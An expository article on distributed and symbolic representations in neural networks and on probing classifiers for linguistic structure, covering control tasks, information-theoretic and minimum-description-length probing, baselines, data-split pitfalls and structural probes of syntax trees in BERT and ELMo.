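# Distributed and symbolic representations in neural networks: what layer-wise probing reveals about linguistic structure

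## Symbolic and distributed representations

A computer can represent a sentence in symbolic or distributed form. A symbolic representation, such as a syntax tree or a logical formula, is built from discrete units that explicit rules combine. A distributed representation is a pattern over many numerical units, in which each item involves many units and each unit helps represent many items. Linguists mostly write their analyses in symbols. The language models behind current chatbots are neural networks that learn to predict words by training on large amounts of text, and they use distributed representations to compute output words from input words.

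For decades, symbolic and distributed representations belonged to rival ways of building language software. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, recounts how programmers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote symbolic rules by hand. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for instance, broke English sentences into subject, verb and object and turned them into commands in a simplified world of blocks. Such programs took a lot of work to build and coped badly with the variety of real language, but anyone could look up which part of a sentence the program had labelled as the subject. Networks trained on text have since replaced these programs, and they contain no entry for "subject" to look up. Researchers therefore try to recover linguistic descriptions from the networks' internal numbers, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them.

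### One unit per item, or many

The usual definitions go back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which considers how a network of simple computing units can represent a set of entities. The most straightforward scheme, a local representation, gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many entities.

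Both halves of that definition matter. If a network reserved three units for each word, every word would be spread over several units and losing one unit would do little harm, but no unit would represent more than one word. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reviews the analysis of the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who called the use of the same units for different contents "superposition" and argued that this is what makes a representation distributed.

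The table below encodes four items in on/off units. The codes are invented for illustration.

| Item | Local code (one unit per item) | Feature code (living, hard, small, large) | Unlabelled code (three units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bat (animal) | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| bat (baseball) | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| climber | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| cave | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

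The feature code and the unlabelled code are both distributed. In the local code any two items are equally different, so the animal is no closer to the climber than to the cave. In the feature code the animal shares a unit with the climber (both are living) and none with the cave. Such overlap makes a network generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the outgoing connections of the units active for chimpanzees. Gorillas activate many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. A local code would need an extra mechanism to get the same effect.

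Whether a code is distributed depends on which items one considers. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* defines the term as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons, and compares it to calling an object "moving", which means little unless one says relative to what. The feature code above is distributed with respect to bats and caves but local with respect to the property of being alive, which has its own unit. A network could likewise be distributed with respect to words and still have one unit for "subject", and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

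Distributed codes also fail differently from local ones, as Hinton and colleagues showed in a small simulation. Their network had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning, and it learned to map 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. There were enough intermediate units to give each word its own, but in the trained network each unit helped represent many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. The researchers then added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy to 64.3%, and retrained the network with a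 few words left out. Accuracy on the omitted words also rose, because all the words shared the same connections.

### Continuous, learned and unreadable

"Distributed", "continuous", "learned" and "unreadable" describe separate properties of a representation. People often use "distributed" as if it meant one of the other three, which is understandable because the representations in today's language models are continuous and learned, and mostly hard to read.

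Take continuity first. Hinton and colleagues carried out their best-known analysis with units that are simply on or off. Suppose the units have to record the position of a dot on a plane. Each unit gets a circular zone and turns on when the dot falls inside it, and the zones overlap. As the dot travels along a straight line, the code changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of edges along the line measures how finely the code locates the dot. The line cuts every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. Accuracy $a$ therefore grows with the number of zones $n$ and their radius $r$, and in a space of $k$ dimensions

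$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Each unit's activity specifies the dot's position less precisely, but the combined activity specifies it more precisely, at least as long as there are few dots to record at once. This code doesn't require continuous values. Conversely, a single unit whose activity rises smoothly with room temperature is a continuous and local representation.

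A distributed code does not have to be learned. McClelland and Kawamoto (1986), in *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing*, built a network that identified who did what to whom in short English sentences, and they set its word vectors by hand. Every noun had values on eight dimensions, including softness, volume and breakability. The flying bat was coded as soft and the baseball bat as hard. For the ambiguous word "bat", the network received the average of the two vectors, with 0.5 on both "soft" and "hard", and had to resolve the ambiguity from the rest of the sentence. Conversely, a local code can be learned. Hinton's lecture gives the example of mixture models, statistical models that sort data into clusters, with one neuron for each cluster.

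The same hand-made vectors show that a distributed code can be readable, since every position had a label. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, treat readability as a matter of degree. They call a representation human-interpretable if each of its dimensions has a specific meaning, and decodable if some procedure can turn the whole into symbols, even when the dimensions are obscure. The unlabelled code in the table is decodable because anyone with the table can translate 1 1 0 back into "bat (animal)", even though the middle unit has no particular meaning.

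Distributed and symbolic representations are also compatible. Hinton and colleagues regarded distributed representations as one way of implementing symbolic schemes in a network, and warned against treating the two as opposites. Researchers still disagree about whether networks that learn from text implement such schemes.

### A sentence in symbols

Symbols provide structure as well as labels. Ferrone and Zanzotto note that rules can combine simple symbols into complex ones in which the simple ones remain recognisable. A local code, which gives each word its own unit, does not guarantee this structure. If one adds up the word vectors for "a cat catches a mouse", the sum records only that "a" occurs twice and the other words once each, so "a mouse catches a cat" gives the same sum.

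A linguist could describe the syntax of the sentence "The bats near the cave chase the climber" with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The verb "chase" is the root. "Bats" depends on it as its subject, and "climber" depends on it as its object. "Cave" depends on "bats", because "near the cave" tells us which bats. The remaining words, "near" and each "the", depend on the nouns they accompany.

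The tree shows which noun the verb agrees with, which word order alone does not. The verb is "chase" rather than "chases" because it agrees with "bats", even though the noun closest to it, "cave", is singular. Millière discusses a sentence with the same structure, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" or "cave" an attractor because it may lead a speaker or a network to use the wrong verb form.

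The tree doesn't show what kind of bats these are. A dictionary lists the animal and the sports equipment as separate senses of the word, and a symbolic description of the sentence attaches the label for the animal. That choice depends on knowing that animals live in caves and chase things, because the grammar doesn't determine it.

The description also includes semantic roles, the parts that participants play in an event. The bats are the agent, which does the chasing, and the climber is the patient, which is chased. Here the agent is also the subject, but the two can differ. McClelland and Kawamoto give the examples "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke", in which the subject is the agent, the instrument and the patient, respectively. They also note that linguists have never agreed on a single list of roles, so the symbols researchers look for in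 a network depend to some extent on whose list they use.

McClelland and Kawamoto observe that any structural description amounts to a set of triples, each with two elements and the relation between them. In the example of the bats and the climber, the set would include (chase, subject, bats), (bats, modifier, cave), (chase, agent, bats) and (chase, patient, climber). The whole set can be written in a few dozen characters.

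### The same sentence in a transformer

Nearly all modern language models use a network design called the transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", according to Millière. Suppose all eight words of the bat sentence stay whole. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "bats" is the same in every sentence, whether the sentence is about caves or baseball.

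The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward block. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to the other tokens it has access to, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the token's own vector. At "chase", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "bats" and little on "cave". Each head has its own trainable settings, so different heads can come to specialise in different relations between words. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's updated vector separately, combining its numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and adds the result back. A separate signal encodes each token's position and so represents word order.

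A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for one token after a given layer. The smaller of the two original versions of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The bat sentence has eight tokens, not counting the special marker tokens that BERT adds, so it produces 8 × 12 = 96 hidden states, or 73,728 numbers. Within a layer, all eight tokens use the same 768 units, but each token has its own values for them.

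Models differ in which tokens a hidden state can draw on. BERT is an encoder that learned by filling in masked words, and its attention runs in both directions. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In BERT, the hidden state for "bats" can therefore reflect the cave, the chasing and the climber mentioned later in the sentence. In Llama it depends only on "The bats", so it is the same as in "The bats near the dugout belong to the pitcher". If Llama identifies the animal sense, the evidence has to appear at a later token, such as "cave" or "chase". Failing to find it at "bats" would not show whether the model had identified the right sense.

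In 1986, Hinton and colleagues sketched a network with one group of units for the agent and another for the patient, so that chimpanzees would be represented in the first group and onions in the second. McClelland and Kawamoto also set aside a block of units for each role that year. In both designs, one could find the agent by looking at its assigned units. Transformer designers reserve no units for subjects or agents, and if training produces a representation of these roles, it need not be confined to a single unit. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write that many networks appear to represent data by adding together "feature vectors", each of which may run across many units. They consider it an open problem how, or whether, networks combine these vectors to represent relations, which would include the relation between a verb and its subject.

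One partial clue is whether a model gives "chase" a higher probability than "chases" after "The bats near the cave". In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues ran tests of this sort on an older type of network trained to predict the next word, and it did much worse than chance when four attractors stood between the subject and the verb. Yoav Goldberg later found that BERT was close to perfect on the same task, so it must be sensitive to which noun governs the verb, at least in sentences like these. But Millière cautions that grammatical output alone might come from shallow statistical patterns, and a correct verb does not show what the hidden states contain.

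Reading the hidden states directly can also mislead. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a local code with one neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A simple classifier trained on those neurons would easily detect "red", but it seems wrong to Olah to say that the code has a feature for red. Similarly, no unit in BERT or Llama is labelled "subject", and a classifier that identifies grammatical subjects might be constructing the category itself. Its success is therefore not enough to show that the network represents subjects.

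## What a probe measures

In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from a network's hidden state alone, in order to study whether the network represents that property. The procedure is simple, but it is much harder to say what a good score means, and most of the methodological literature is about that question.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants to find where in BERT each word's part of speech can be read off needs text in which people have already labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used the Penn Treebank, an English collection with 45 part-of-speech labels and almost 40,000 training sentences.

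A researcher runs sentences through the model with its weights frozen, so that training the probe can't change the model, and stores the hidden state for every word at every layer. When the model splits a word into fragments, she has to choose how to represent the word as a single vector. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the vector of the last fragment, while *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) averages the vectors of all the fragments.

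She then trains a separate probe for each layer. The probe receives one hidden state at a time, such as the 768 numbers for "bats" after layer 5, and outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts the probe's weights, not the model's, to raise the probability of the correct labels. Finally, she tests each probe on sentences not used in training and plots accuracy against layer. The plot has 12 points for the smaller BERT, or 13 with the input vectors. Some studies instead train one probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers, and others predict distances in a syntax tree rather than labels.

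The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks and compared its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of the test images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block probed. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the categories easy to separate, so the gradual improvement in earlier layers was a by-product.

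### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each label. Multiplying a row by $h$ and adding the matching number in $b$ gives a score for that label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A two-layer probe puts a set of intermediate units in between:

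$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)).$$

The function $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the formula leaves out the constant terms.

The intermediate units in a two-layer probe let it respond to combinations of the network's units. For example, a network might mark a noun as plural by turning on exactly one of two units, and as singular by turning on both or neither. A linear probe cannot decode this, because any weights that raise the "plural" score for each unit alone raise it further for both together. A two-layer probe can use an intermediate unit to detect when both are on and lower the score.

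If a two-layer probe beats a linear one, the hidden states may hold the property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. But the two-layer probe also has many more weights, so it might do better by learning more about English from the labelled sentences, whatever form the hidden states take. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with an input layer and two layers that take context into account. Its vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 labels has about 46,000 weights, while a two-layer probe with 1,000 intermediate units has over a million. For part of speech, the linear probe scored 97.2% and the two-layer probe 97.3%. The gap was larger when the probes had to pick out the word that each word depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a two-layer probe scored 92.3%.

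A low score is also ambiguous, because the property may be missing or this kind of probe may just be unable to read it from this layer. *Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper on detecting whether a model has already seen its test questions, therefore treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a property is absent.

### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can score well on part of speech without finding any grammar in the vectors. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a hidden state reveals which word it belongs to, the probe can simply learn from its training data that "cave" is a noun and "near" a preposition. Testing on new sentences does not rule this out, because most of their words also appear in the training data.

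Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorize by giving it a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part-of-speech label, which the word kept every time it occurred. "Bats" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence, and "chase" a number. Grammar and context don't help predict these labels, so a probe has to identify the word from its vector and remember its label. It can only guess at words that were not in the training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

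| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe learned nonsense labels almost as well as real ones. Reducing it to ten intermediate units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task but removed much of its ability to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

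For example, a linear probe might get 95% on the real task and 70% on the control, while a nonlinear probe gets 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 25 and 5 points. The nonlinear probe is two points more accurate on the real task, but it can memorise an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so it may have gained those points by storing facts about individual words. The linear probe is less able to memorise labels and still reaches 95%, which is better evidence that the vectors group words by part of speech.

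The control task measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to succeed. The nonlinear probe may have memorised much less on the real task, so it does not follow that only 5 of its 97 points came from the vectors. A selectivity of 25 also does not measure how much grammar the vectors contain. The more selective probe is not always the better choice, because it would miss a property that is encoded nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a two-layer probe may be better for syntactic dependencies.

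The layer with the highest probe accuracy may not have the highest selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe relies on this. If so, the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about which layer represents part of speech better.

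The same result exposes a weakness of the method. Control accuracy was supposed to reflect the probe alone, yet it varies with the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a technique that gets labels from a language model through a prompt. The technique scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can help with the control task even when the labels are random. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation in itself. They argue that speakers also memorise properties of words, so a good account of linguistic knowledge should not automatically penalise memorisation.

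Selectivity also depends on the property being probed. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in six languages. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as past tense or plural, but close to zero for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". This was true even in early layers, where linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the probes mostly memorised dictionary forms. But a probe can do little except memorise on this task, because there are thousands of possible answers, each shared by only a few word forms. It has to learn the real labels almost one by one, as it does the random labels used to measure selectivity.

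Control tasks fit properties of single words best, as Belinkov notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). For other properties, researchers have to work out which shortcut a probe might take and randomise the labels in a way that controls for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let the model solve the task if copied into another run. Early states in the chain work more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

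### Why the sentence already holds the answer

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation $R$ holds about a label $T$, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label $T$ before one sees the representation $R$, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty after. A probe's average loss on test data can't fall below $H(T\mid R)$, apart from sampling error, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information $R$ carries about $T$. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, which is the opposite of the usual advice. A probe can learn to predict $T$ from $R$ only if $R$ carries information about $T$, so "the probe found the property" and "the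 probe learned the task" aren't rival explanations.

The next step is more damaging. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ by a fixed procedure, with no outside help, and processing can't add information about the label. The vectors therefore hold at most as much as the sentence. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is very likely with hundreds of continuous values, then one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they can't hold less either. Hence

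$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T;S).$$

If a network, trained or untrained, keeps sentences distinct, its representations contain as much information about parts of speech as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

The result is limited in decoders such as Llama, where a single hidden state can lack information that later words in the sentence provide.

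For BERT, the objection helps to pin down what a layer-by-layer curve shows. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, start from the same formulation. They split a probe's loss into parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{approximation error}.$$

The last term, the approximation error, is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible predictions from the same vectors. $H(T)$ is the same for every layer, and by the argument above so is $I(T;R)$, at least once the network has mixed in the context. Any difference in loss between layers must then come from the approximation error, so the curve measures how easily this probe can learn to extract the property from the form it takes in each layer, given this amount of data.

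Alain and Bengio had already argued that it is worth measuring how easily information can be extracted. They print a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the photograph. In their view, networks exist to turn data into a form that is convenient for computation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, but they urge the field to define "easier" properly, since the number of layers in a probe does not define it.

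### Measuring the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a definition based on data compression. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible labels and no other knowledge, each label takes $\log_2 45 \approx 5.5$ bits. If Alice and Bob both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, the label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get him one.

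One way of counting it, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first 0.1% of them at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has them all. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + C_2 + C_3 + \dots + C_m,$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $C_j$ is the cost of block $j$ in bits when the probe has learned from all the blocks before it. A representation gets a short code if a probe can learn the property from few examples. The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

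$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights $\theta$, which grows as their learned distribution $\beta$ moves away from a distribution $\alpha$ that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. This pushes the probe to drop any unit it doesn't need. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels $y_i$ given the hidden states $x_i$.

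Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random labels, so by accuracy alone the random labels looked better represented. But they were harder to learn, with an online code of 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real labels. On the first contextual layer, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. There the variational method cut the probe's two sets of 1,000 intermediate units to 55 and 35 for the real task, but kept 272 and 260 for the control.

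Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to changes in the experimental set-up. On the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight out of ten probe designs, while codelength was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Which of the two contextual layers had the higher accuracy could depend on the random seed used in training.

These results answer much of the objection. The information in the vectors limits how few bits Alice can use to send the labels once Bob has the probe, but the number of bits needed to send the probe depends on how the vectors arrange that information. The method is still in use; *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because ordinary probe results depend so heavily on training settings. Codelength still depends on the type of probe and the dataset, as Belinkov points out, and information that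 a small classifier can extract easily may not be easy for the next layer of a transformer to use.

### Baselines

Belinkov uses a hypothetical probing result of 87.8 to show that a score cannot be judged high or low without a comparison. Always guessing the most frequent label gives a minimum baseline, but beating it is rarely impressive.

Static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, are a tougher baseline. Anything a probe can do with them doesn't require context. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static vectors, in eleven languages. Their estimates of the information about part of speech were higher for BERT in only five languages. In the other six, the estimates were slightly lower for BERT. The true amount can't be lower, so the probes must have been imperfect. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends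 on, the estimates were higher for BERT in every language, but the largest gap was only 12%, in English.

BERT's 12% gain over fastText looks small because it is a share of the total uncertainty about English relations, 4.48 bits. FastText vectors reduce that uncertainty to 1.00 bit, and BERT reduces it to 0.45. BERT therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a general rule. The floor is the best score available from some simple input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input. A probe's result then becomes

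$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learned to pool the results of several scientific studies, a task where he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When he switched to a different kind of data, the probe's score for one key quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the switch and 82% after it, so the lower score did not indicate that the representation had broken down. Nobody knows the true ceiling for natural language, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

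Probes can also be tested on an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the model but random weights. It mixes information from neighbouring words without having learned anything about them, yet probes on such networks do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained case. Voita and Titov's codelengths also separate trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Their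 probes scored 97.8% on the trained layer and 95.7% on the random one, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

Sometimes the best baseline for a probe is a classifier that doesn't use the network. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a published probe that detected with 95.1% accuracy whether the model Qwen3-32B was reasoning about being tested. On the same sentences, a classifier that used only which words were present reached 96.5%, relying on words such as "test" and "hypothetical". The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model internally represents being tested. The original study also changed the model's behaviour by shifting its hidden states along the probe's direction. That intervention provides evidence about what the model uses, which decoding alone can't provide.

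### Overlap between training and test data

All these comparisons assume a fair test set, which is difficult to build for language because sentences share words, topics and sources. The most direct remedy for shared vocabulary is to keep some words out of training and test on those. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of moral judgements, lists this among its standard checks, along with testing on paraphrases of the original sentences.

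*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of near-identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. If a random split puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that matches the test item to its twin gives the wrong answer. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%, so anyone who used the faulty split to choose a layer would have based the choice on an artefact.

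Picking the best layer from a curve inflates the result, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has memorised a text, measured this effect by shuffling the labels 200 times and recording the best accuracy across five depths of a small model each time. The study also counts a probe that is consistently wrong as consistently right, which raises scores further. As a result, a real score had to exceed 92.9%, rather than the chance level of 50%, to beat 95% of the shuffled ones.

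A probe can pass all of these checks and still depend on the collection of texts it was trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On new texts from the same collections, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human grades. On other collections, the lead shrank to 0.043. The paper suggests that the probes may have picked up on the topics and language of the texts.

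## Syntactic trees in hidden states

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states represent the dependency tree of a whole sentence, which a probe that labels one word at a time cannot show. They checked whether words that are close together in the tree also have vectors that are close together. In ELMo and BERT they largely do, once a linear map has picked out the relevant part of each vector.

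### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The bats near the cave chase the climber", "bats" is one link from "chase", while "cave" is two links away because the path runs through "bats". These distances determine the tree's shape, since two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is one.

Hidden states also encode much that has nothing to do with syntax, so the raw distances between them need not match the tree. The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each hidden state $h$ to a new vector $Bh$, often a shorter one. Training adjusts $B$ so that the squared distance between two mapped words comes as close as possible to $d_T$, the number of links between them:

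$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|.$$

The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

For a new sentence, the researcher calculates the squared distance between every pair of words and builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of links in the human-annotated tree that also appear in the reconstructed one, ignoring direction and type.

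Suppose $B$ maps the four main words of the bat sentence to these invented points: "chase" to (0, 0, 0), "bats" to (1, 0, 0), "climber" to (0, 1, 0) and "cave" to (1, 0, 1).

| Pair | Difference between the points | Squared distance | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase, bats | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, climber | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| bats, cave | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cave | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
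| bats, climber | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| climber, cave | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The spanning tree consists of the three pairs at distance one, which are the correct links. In the sentence, "cave" is next to "chase" and "bats" is four words before "chase", but "bats" is nearer to "chase" in the mapped space. Hewitt and Manning suggest that such a geometry could explain how a network makes a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them.

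They found by trial that squared distances fit better than plain ones, but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. If the root of the tree is at the origin, and every other word is one unit away from the word it depends on, in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, then two words $m$ links apart are separated by $m$ perpendicular unit steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared distance is $m$. The points in the example follow this construction. It needs $n-1$ dimensions for a tree of $n$ words, so the full eight-word sentence needs seven.

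Plain distances cannot match the tree. "Bats" is linked to three words ("the", "cave" and "chase"), and any two of these are two links apart. If plain distances equaled the number of links, "bats" would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of these words, which is impossible for three separate points.

Coenen and colleagues also point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore approximate this layout by placing each word a random unit step from the word it depends on, without any overall plan of the tree. BERT's actual layout is less regular. Under the trained map, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of link, whereas in the ideal layout it would always be 1.

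### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. They trained a second probe to make the squared length of each mapped vector equal the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The word with the smallest depth is the predicted root.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
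| ELMo's input vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's input vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

In the first row, linking every word to its neighbour gets almost half the syntactic links in English right from word order alone. ELMo scored 17 points higher than the untrained network, which is the fairest baseline, and the larger BERT scored almost 23 points higher.

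The tree also occupies relatively few dimensions. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that $B$ could output and saw no improvement beyond 64 or 128, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024. They acknowledged that a more powerful probe would almost certainly recover more links, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that one fixed map makes the distance between every two words reflect their distance in the tree.

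BERT is old but still a good subject for this probe. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared five models in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, and the smaller BERT scored highest, three points above GPT-J, a decoder with six billion weights. This may be partly because GPT-J's hidden state for a noun cannot reflect a verb that comes later.

### Adding direction and type

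Distances alone don't show which noun is the subject of "chase" and which is the object. In the worked example, "bats" and "climber" are both at distance one from the verb. "The climber chases the bats" could have the same distances, with the subject and object swapped.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the angle. Their Polar Probe is also a single linear map, but its training has a second objective. For every link $e$ in the annotated trees, take the difference between the hidden states of the two words. After mapping, differences for links of the same type should point in the same direction, and differences for links of different types should be perpendicular:

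$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e,e'} \big(\cos(Be, Be') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs of links compared, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if not. Training minimises the structural probe's loss plus ten times this loss. To classify a new link, the researchers choose the type whose average direction lies along the line most nearly parallel to the link. They determine which word depends on the other by checking whether the link points forwards or backwards along that line.

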